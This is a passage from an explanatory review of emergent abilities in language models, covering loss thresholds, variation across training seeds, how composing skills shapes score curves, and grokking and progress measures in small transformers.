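where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. If the score stays at chance until the loss reaches η, it stays at chance until N reaches N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). More training text lowers the loss and therefore the required size, which is why a smaller model can overtake a larger one. Du and colleagues accordingly call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

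Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat, then began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, which a model can get without reading the question. Du and colleagues make the same objection to the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for LaMDA tasks. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown.

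This is good evidence that strict scoring doesn't explain the late improvement on multiple-choice exams. It doesn't settle the question for the word problems, because Du and colleagues scored those only by exact answers, so the earlier argument about long answers (that accuracy behaves like p^L) could still apply. In their results, scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so "sudden" is too strong a word, although extrapolating the flat part of the curve would still miss the rise.

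### What later work did to the loss threshold

The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. Within one family, the idea has held up reasonably well. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) covers models that have to recall a sequence from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to do so from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes made the transition at nearly the same loss, about 0.065 for one ability and slightly above 0.1 for another. In one comparison, a model labelled "tiny" made the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

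Across families, loss is a much poorer guide. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, were noisy, had no trend, or stayed low and then rose suddenly. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code. A common-sense test had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used more answer options. A bend in the curve may therefore depend on the experimental set-up as well as on the ability.

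The standard version of MMLU, for example, shows the model four options and asks for a letter. In the "cloze" version, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The models averaged 25.9% on the standard version, barely above chance, but 37.5% on the cloze version, where their scores had risen steadily during training. They had evidently learned some of the answers but could not yet pick the right letter.

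Madaan and colleagues then trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its score on the standard version jumped and overtook its cloze score. The jump appeared in accuracy and also in the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous metric, but much of the sudden gain seems to have been the ability to use the question format. Two of the co-authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also written the paper that attributed jumps to the metric.

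### Two clusters of runs

None of these experiments shows whether a jump would recur at the same scale if the researchers retrained the models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. They mainly trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the units, so that every carry came before the digit that needed it. Extra symbols marked each digit's position.

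They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12, and at each size trained 200 models that differed only in their seeds. Every model answered 64,000 test problems, so a small test set cannot explain the low scores. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one with low accuracy on 40-digit additions and the other with high accuracy.

This can produce a jump. Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 95%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points with each step in model size. Three laboratories each train one model at each size.

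| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 41% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 60% | 59% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 77% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Labs A and B both see an ability appear suddenly, but at different model sizes, and Lab C sees an erratic curve. With these probabilities, a lab has a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success. The average over many runs rises by 18 points at every step, with no jump.

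Broadly, the most common score on the addition task jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the additions right. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy grew gradually with size, except between two and three layers.

Curves from single seeds can look very different. In a second task, models had to count from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. Among 250 seeds, the two extremes were seed 93, which gave the sharpest jump across model sizes, and seed 205, which gave the straightest line. A given seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

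On the counting task, average performance also fell over a range of network widths before improving again. Successful runs kept getting better throughout that range, but fewer runs succeeded. A temporary fall in the chance of success could also explain the cases that Jason Wei considers the best evidence for real jumps, in which performance falls before it rises. Nobody has repeated those large training runs to check.

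### The clusters under a continuous score

Exact scoring might have split the runs artificially, by exaggerating small differences in their error rates per digit. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each answer a continuous error score, the highest loss on any of its tokens, and averaged this over the test problems:

error = average over problems of (maximum over tokens of the loss).

This score can't exaggerate small differences the way exact match does. If two models' losses differ by at most 0.1 on every token, their error scores also differ by at most 0.1. So if there is a wide gap between the clusters, the losses must differ by at least as much on some tokens.

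The addition runs still formed two clusters, most clearly at the sizes where successes and failures were more evenly balanced. The split was weaker for counting. Even at the size where it was clearest, with about a quarter of the runs failing, the failures formed only a low, wide bump in the distribution of error scores. Zhao and colleagues avoided averaging over all tokens because the models got most tokens right even when they failed, so an average would have hidden more of the difference between successful and failed runs. For the same reason, a smooth curve of average loss could be misleading on other tasks where errors are rare.

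### Minimum capacity and the visible jump

The smallest networks never managed the longer additions. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. Most runs at those sizes still failed. The most common score jumped at a larger size, and the distribution of scores changed gradually between the two sizes. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have reported the larger size as the threshold, although smaller networks could already learn the task.

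Zhao and colleagues call the size at which successful runs first appear the minimum capacity for the task. The counting results support a real limit, since one-layer networks of every width they tried were almost perfect on sequences of 30 and all failed on sequences of 60. But finding no successes doesn't prove that success is impossible. If 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%. Longer training or different settings might also lower the limit.

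In one grammar experiment, models had to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" The training questions fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary. The shortcut would give "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Of 80 three-layer models, most scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored zero. The extra layers made the models more consistent but did not ensure that they learned the correct rule.

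Zhao and colleagues also varied the training sentences. When 10% of the plain statements had a structure that favoured the correct rule, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%, with the runs again split between the two rules. A gradual rise in the chance of success therefore doesn't explain every jump in the average, unless the rise happened between the neighbouring mixtures tested.

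### Repeated runs of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

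| Share of MMLU data | MMLU accuracy over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around or above 25% in all runs |

A score near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, means the model failed to produce a valid answer. The split at 10% is therefore mainly between models that learned to answer with a letter and models that didn't, although some in the upper cluster also recovered part of their earlier knowledge. As in the results from Madaan and colleagues, the abrupt change comes largely from the question format.

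The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU questions. A statistical test for more than one peak gave a p-value below 0.001, and the loss also separated groups of poor models that accuracy had not distinguished. But training loss had a single peak across the 80 runs. Models with very similar training loss could therefore differ sharply on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Du and colleagues that equal loss means equal performance. Du and colleagues trained each combination of model size and training length only once, so their curves could not show differences between seeds.

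With 10% MMLU data, all 80 runs of the larger 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around chance or above. This fits the idea that success becomes more likely with size, but the larger models also went through the training data five times and the smaller ones only twice, so the effect of size alone is uncertain.

Partial reinitialisation also can't show how much full pretraining varies. All 80 runs started with the same lower layers, already trained during Qwen's original training, so the models were relearning an ability rather than acquiring it for the first time. Fully independent runs might vary more, because their lower layers would differ too, or less, because a full training run offers far more data and time to recover from a bad start.

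### Evidence from full pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared smaller Pythia language models at five sizes, each trained from scratch with ten different seeds. Benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size where the loss had suddenly spiked. This seems to be evidence against the runs forming two clusters, but every model was still at chance on the hardest benchmarks, so those results can't show whether runs would split into successes and failures once some began to succeed.

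Averages can also hide differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual answers between runs with different seeds, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with the same accuracy were often right about different questions. This fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that some Pythia runs never learned to continue a repeated number sequence.

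Results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the training data was fixed. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, was relatively stable. Large differences do not necessarily mean that the runs fall into two clusters. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, but stopped training while accuracy on MMLU was still near chance. The jump at 800 billion tokens occurred in their 13-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once.

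### What each side has to concede

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a gradual change can underlie an abrupt curve. In the addition experiments, though, the gradual change is in the share of training runs that succeed. Individual models still differ sharply under a continuous metric, so changing the metric won't smooth every curve.

Wei and colleagues are right that some jumps are real differences between models, and the minimum capacity needed for a task is a kind of threshold. But if a fifth of small models learn a task, the ability is not absent from small models, and the size at which it first appears in a published curve depends partly on luck. In the plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against using a single model to judge what models of its size can do.

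Given these results, predicting a jump means predicting the probability that a training run succeeds. Someone with many small runs could extrapolate the share that succeed and forecast, say, a 60% chance at a larger size. That forecast would be correct for models of that size as a group, but a developer who trains only one would still not know whether it will succeed.

### An experiment that could decide

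The explanations make different predictions about repeated runs at sizes on both sides of a jump.

| Explanation | Runs of the same size | Continuous metric as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Similar results | Smooth improvement in every run |
| A fixed threshold | Similar results | A bend or jump at the same size in every run |
| A rising chance of success | Two clusters near the jump | Jumps at different sizes, while the share of successes rises gradually |

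A convincing test would use full pretraining at several large model sizes, with many random seeds at each. The researchers would have to choose the tasks, question formats and metrics in advance, because with enough combinations some will show a jump, or two clusters, by chance. They would need to report results for individual abilities as well as benchmark averages.

If training at a given size succeeded half the time, ten runs would almost certainly include both successes and failures. But if each run had only a one-in-ten chance of success, all ten would fail about a third of the time, so finding the minimum capacity would take more than ten runs per size. Repeating the 13-billion-parameter run ten times up to its jump at 800 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly twice the computation used to train GPT-3, and would cover only one size.

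## Whether composing parts must produce a jump

Repeated training runs can show that individual models differ sharply on a task, but not why. One possible reason is that the task requires several skills, and a model fails it if any of them fails. In the simplest case, k skills work independently, each with probability s, so the chance of solving the task is s^k. The table shows this for three skills, alongside two other ways they could contribute to a score.

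| Chance s that each skill works | All three required (s³) | Each earns a third of the score | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The shape of the curve depends on how the three skills combine. When all three are required, the score stays low for a long time and rises late. When each skill adds to the score separately, it rises steadily, and when the skills can replace one another, it rises early.

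The late rise is limited because the curve of s^k is never more than k times as steep as the curve of s. If three skills improve slowly with scale, a task that needs all of them can improve at most three times as fast. Multiplication can make a smooth improvement look abrupt on a coarse plot, but it can't create a true break in the curve.

### Steps in the task and tokens in the answer

The formula is the same as p^L, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right, but its factors are skills or internal steps, which may not appear in the answer. Naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands takes two steps, from the tower to France and from France to Paris, but the answer is one word. Partial credit for individual tokens therefore can't show whether a model is getting better at the first step. Copying a ten-token password, by contrast, takes one skill but many tokens.

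Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from a curve of final scores, and both may hold. Long addition, for example, needs several skills and has an answer of several digits. To separate the explanations, researchers could vary the length of the answer with the steps fixed, then vary the number of steps with the length fixed.

Multiplication also doesn't show that parts interact inside the network. If someone asks for a poem that is short, rhymes and avoids the letter "e", the poem fails when it breaks any one rule, even if the network handles each rule separately. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that each added constraint left models with about 92% of their previous success rate, so nine more would cut it roughly in half. The paper explains this without assuming that particular constraints conflict. A constant factor produces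 a steady decline with no threshold, although the paper calls the result a phase transition. The two-step question about Paris is different because the second step has to use the result of the first.

### An image generator that learned colour last

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The researchers trained a model on a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property, then asked it for the other four combinations. The small blue triangle was the hardest because it differs from every training example in at least two properties.

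Classifiers estimated three probabilities for each generated image: that its shape, its colour and its size were right. The score was the product of the three. Rough shapes and sizes were right by about the fourth pass through the training data, but objects stayed mostly red until about the tenth. Blue appeared around the 20th pass for combinations that differed from the training data in one property, and around the 40th for the small blue triangle. The triangle's score then rose suddenly, whereas a score that added the three probabilities improved more smoothly.

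Okawa and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to multiplication, but their breakdown by property suggests that multiplication explains only why earlier progress barely raised the score. If shape and size are always right and colour is right 5% of the time, the product is 0.05, though the average is 0.68. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product is roughly the accuracy on colour, so the speed of the late rise must come from how quickly accuracy on colour improves.

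They also offer a toy model. In each time step, a network learns each skill it still lacks with probability p, and it never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

For p = 0.1, this gives approximately the following times.

| Skills required | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
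| 3 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 15 | 26 | 43 |

Going from 10% to 90% takes 21 steps with one skill and 28 with ten, so the rise is slower with ten. The ten-skill rise looks much sharper on a logarithmic axis, which most scaling curves use, because it runs from step 15 to step 43, only about a threefold increase. These figures are probabilities over many networks. A single network in this model gains the combined ability all at once, when it learns the last missing skill, because the model assumes that each skill is learned in one step.

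The experiments track changes over training time rather than across model sizes. In one case, composition failed. When all the small objects in the training data were triangles, the model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on missing combinations didn't reliably fix this.

### Lower loss and larger combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) does address scale. It divides a model's loss into a part that no model can remove, because several next words are often reasonable, and an excess that reflects the model's mistakes. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess.

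The theory assumes that understanding a text takes k skills, drawn at random from a very large set, and that a model's errors on simple questions about the text closely track its excess loss. Competence at a skill is the share of texts using that skill on which the model answers correctly, and competence at a pair is the same share for texts that use both skills. Because each text mixes skills at random, a small set of misunderstood texts can't include a large share of the texts for many skills, so low loss guarantees competence at most skills.

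The main result extends this to combinations of skills. If the excess loss halves, the theory guarantees at least the competence at pairs that it previously guaranteed at single skills. Another halving does the same for groups of four. When failures are rare, s^k behaves similarly. If two skills each fail 10% of the time, the pair fails 19% of the time. If each skill's failure rate falls to 5%, the pair's falls to just under 10%.

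So in this theory, composition produces a delay but no jump. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. The number of combinations a model can handle is surprising. 10,000 skills can form about 10³² sequences of eight, far more than a training set of 10¹³ tokens could contain, so a model competent at most of these sequences must combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

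The theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It assumes that loss falls as the scaling law predicts. A network that couldn't combine skills would make mistakes that kept its loss high, so this assumption already implies that the network can combine them. The theory's guarantees also hold only on average, for text like the training data, so a network could meet them and still fail on unusual combinations.

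### Facts that join up

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied a case where the threshold comes from connections between many facts. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words belong together (a man can walk, but a telephone can't). The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The transformers saw only some of the valid pairs and had to infer the rest.

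Learning went through three phases. The networks produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, they went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to always doing so. Accuracy at matching entities with descriptive properties improved little until roughly 10,000 steps, then climbed to between 30% and 35%. Memorised pairs could explain an accuracy of at most 20%. Performance on other tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order, improved shortly after these changes.

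To explain the last phase, Lubana and colleagues treat the training data as a graph, with a line between each entity and each property that appear together. If "man" and "lawyer" both appear with "tall", and "man" also appears with "walk", a path of lines connects "lawyer" to "walk". With few lines, the graph consists of small, separate clusters, so most such paths don't exist. One large cluster starts to form when the number of lines passes about

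√(number of entities × number of properties).

Percolation is the sudden growth of connected clusters. For one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 400 connected pairs out of 162,000 possible ones. No single pair causes the change, so this is a good example of an effect that depends on how parts connect. But the theory predicts a change in slope rather than a jump, because just past the threshold the largest cluster grows in proportion to the number of connections above it. In the experiments, accuracy on descriptive properties also changed slope and then rose roughly with the logarithm of training time.

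The theory predicts that with four times as many properties, the bend comes after twice as many steps. The results for descriptive properties matched this prediction. But for unscrambling sentences, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as many steps. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. The theory is therefore better at predicting when the networks learn the structure of the data than when they can use it in another task. As in the work on image generators, the horizontal axis is training, not network size.

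### Many jumps in a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask how loss can fall smoothly if individual abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Larger networks learn more quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant, then a network that has learned n quanta has an excess loss roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls along a smooth power law as networks grow.

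They tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd. Loss on individual subtasks dropped abruptly, and it dropped later for rarer subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks still followed a power law. This is the reverse of the metric argument, in which smooth improvement produces an apparent jump.

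Results on real text are less clear-cut. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta each help a little with those tokens, much as many genes influence height. They concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one run per size. They also acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps.

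Here the suddenness comes from an assumption about the parts, not from combining them. If a task needs several quanta at once, the ability appears when the network learns the rarest of them. If the quanta contribute separately and the network learns them at very different sizes, performance improves gradually. Mixed benchmarks smooth the curve further. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), which also models skills as a random graph, shows that when a task has subtasks of different difficulty, their sharp rises average into a gentler one.

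According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts how fast loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A rival "Domino" model gives the same exponent for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published scaling laws, though it doesn't fully describe them either.

### Skills in the theories and parts in the network

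None of these theories equates its skills with parts of a network that researchers have located by ablation or patching. Okawa and colleagues measure properties of finished images. Arora and Goyal don't need to know what the skills are. The clusters in the percolation model are in the training data.

Michaud and colleagues come closest, since they define a quantum as a module inside the network. To look for quanta, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how the loss on each one depended on the parameters of the smallest Pythia model. If two predictions use the same module, adjusting the same parameters should improve both. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. Michaud and colleagues present the groups as examples of skills for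 others to study, and do not claim to have found the mechanisms.

A skill that looks like a single unit from outside may not be a reusable part. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) left language models unchanged and trained short blocks of input vectors, each of which made the model perform one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number. With two blocks in the same prompt, the models performed both operations correctly at most 7.6% of the time on average. When the models performed the operations in separate calls, with the first result passed to the second call, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

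They then trained blocks alongside particular partners, and on two models the median accuracy for pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. Replacing the partners with other blocks that performed the same operations cut the median to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though each replacement worked at least 90% of the time on its own. Whether two skills combined therefore depended on details that testing each skill separately doesn't measure. Skills that a model acquires in ordinary training may fit together better than blocks added afterwards.

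### When the skills are there and the combination is not

Ordinary language models show a similar gap on two-step questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test with 20 such questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all the single-step questions correctly but only 12 of the combined ones, compared with the 20 expected from s². Models often gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

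The gap between doing each step and combining them shrinks with scale, but slowly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) considers only examples where a model can do each step separately. The Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters failed to combine the steps in 72% of these examples. The 405-billion-parameter model failed in 39%, no better than the 70-billion one. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly, but models of every size tested stayed at chance on held-out questions that combined two facts. The paper attributes this to the training data rather than a lack of capacity.

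Studies of the models' internals suggest that the process often fails at the second step. Earlier work cited in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that lower layers find the intermediate answer and upper layers use it to look up the final one. Signs of the first step get stronger in larger models, while performance on the second barely changes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that networks often retrieve the right intermediate answer but don't use it in higher layers.

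The simple formula therefore needs another factor, making it c × s^k, where c is the chance that the network connects the skills when each of them works. The formula does not determine how c changes with scale. Even if every skill improves smoothly, c could rise gradually, jump, or stay near zero. A jump in c would also be the clearest link between emergence with scale and compositional emergence, because connecting the skills is not part of any single skill.

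### Tracking the components first

The broadest test so far, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. It scored each one separately in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved during training. In 54 of 76 cases, a combination reached the chosen accuracy no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it came before one component, and in three it came before both.

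This order would be expected if combinations usually depend on their components, but it doesn't test whether the accuracies multiply. The exceptions show that a network need not solve a task through the steps its designers had in mind. Liu and colleagues stress that the dependencies come from how they built the tasks and may not exist inside the models.

They also recorded a vector of internal activity for each task and used similarities between these vectors to predict how accuracy on a combination would change during training. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Predicting from the simple tasks alone raised the average error by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Combinations seem to share something that their components lack, which fits the idea of a separate connecting step. However, the vectors came from correct answers, so this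 method can't examine a combined ability before it appears.

A more decisive experiment would start with models too small to do the combined task, with several seeds at each size. Researchers would measure each component skill in the same question format, use ablation to locate the parts of the network that carry it out, and publish a forecast of the combined score before testing larger models. If the combined score followed the product of the component scores, multiplication would be enough to explain its rise. If it stayed well below the product and then rose while the component scores hardly changed, the smaller models would have lacked the connection between the skills.

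Patching could then test that connection directly. In a model that knows both facts but can't answer the two-step question, researchers could insert the internal representation of "France" where the second step should read it. If the model then answered "Paris", the second step already worked and lacked only its input. Baherwani and colleagues did something similar with attention patterns, but they chose the attention heads after the ability appeared. Choosing the parts beforehand would test whether knowing the components is enough to predict the combination.

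## Whether a jump shows that a new mechanism has formed

Combining parts does not have to make performance jump, but a jump could still be a reliable sign that a new mechanism has just formed. Grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones, is a good test of this. The networks are small enough for researchers to work out how a fully trained one solves its task and then look for the same mechanism earlier in training.

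### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each epoch was one pass through these training pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random seeds they show.

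The network learned a method that resembles adding on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so adding 9 and 5 means turning the hand by 270° and then by 150°. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. The network does this on a circle with 113 positions and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where a and b are the two numbers, w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
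2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With a single value of k, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores for five values of k, its "key frequencies". The right answer scores 1 at all five, while a wrong answer that scores high at one scores low at others. If the five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

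Ablation supports this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten activation directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they removed all the other frequencies from the output, loss fell by 70%. The circuit is a clear case of compositional emergence, because the separate angles don't give the sum and the step that combines them needs the angles as input. It also has the kind of compact description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

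### Two losses and three phases

The researchers knew the key frequencies, so they went back through training and used two quantities to measure the circuit separately from the rest of the network.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task without interference from the rest of the network.
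- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for pairs that it had memorised.

Together they divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
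| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit grew gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The jump came during cleanup, when the network lost what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, a training rule that constantly pulls parameters towards zero. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

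A simpler model makes it easier to see how removing something can raise accuracy so much. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a classifier with one useful feature and many irrelevant ones, which it can use to fit its training examples. Its accuracy on new examples is

Φ(θ/‖w‖),

where θ is the contribution of the useful feature, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights on the irrelevant ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose θ stays at 0.9. If ‖w‖ is 1.5, accuracy is 73%, and if ‖w‖ shrinks to 0.5, accuracy is 96%, although the classifier has learned nothing more about the useful feature. In this model grokking can happen without weight decay, so similar curves can have different causes.

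Cleanup in the addition network involved more than removal. The circuit was also still improving, since restricted loss kept falling and its curve bent at about the time the jump began. The jump does mark a change inside the network, but the mechanism first appeared earlier, and someone who looked only at test accuracy would have dated it thousands of epochs too late.

Memorising and following the rule may also be less distinct than the division into three phases implies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between layers grows fastest. The other frequencies also grow during memorisation, so the memorised solution is already a noisy version of the final one. Weight decay then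 removes these other frequencies while the dominant one keeps growing, and test loss drops sharply. A slower stage begins after about 10,000 steps, in which weight decay refines the same mechanism and accuracy gradually approaches 100%.

### Hidden progress on a flat curve

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) had already argued that a flat curve can hide steady learning. In its task, a network receives a string of random bits and must determine whether the number of ones in a small hidden subset is odd. With 50 bits, three of them relevant, there are 19,600 possible subsets. As in the other parity tasks, finding two of the three relevant bits does not help. Error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

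Training probably doesn't find the right subset by trying subsets at random. If it did, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but in a million random trials none succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues instead found gradual amplification, which they could analyse exactly in an idealised network. For three relevant bits, it multiplies three weighted sums, each containing one of those bits. All the weights start at 1. The weight w on a relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights, so

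dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. If each sum covers 100 bits, the irrelevant bits add noise of about 10, so the network does little better than chance until the weight is close to 10, when about nine-tenths of the time has passed. Barak and colleagues prove that as the number of bits grows, such networks spend almost all of training with an error of at least 49%. As in the toy model for induction heads, performance can jump without any one part forming after the others.

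"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" calls a quantity that reveals gradual learning while the loss is still flat a progress measure. The paper used the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This rose during the plateau and behaved differently when the labels were pure noise. Nanda and colleagues adopted the idea and wanted a measure that changes more smoothly than the behaviour, comes before it and is causally linked to it.

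### Measures that need the answer first

Restricted loss is weak as a warning because researchers need the key frequencies to calculate it, and they got those from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. Barez and colleagues likewise find that nearly all the field's evidence for early warnings comes from looking back over saved checkpoints. The weight-change measure depends less on hindsight, since researchers can calculate it without knowing which bits matter.

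The measures also do not always change well before test loss improves. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested versions of them on networks that judge whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). The plateau lasted thousands of epochs, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. The overall change in the weights levelled off early in training, and the internal signal for the rule grew only when test loss improved.

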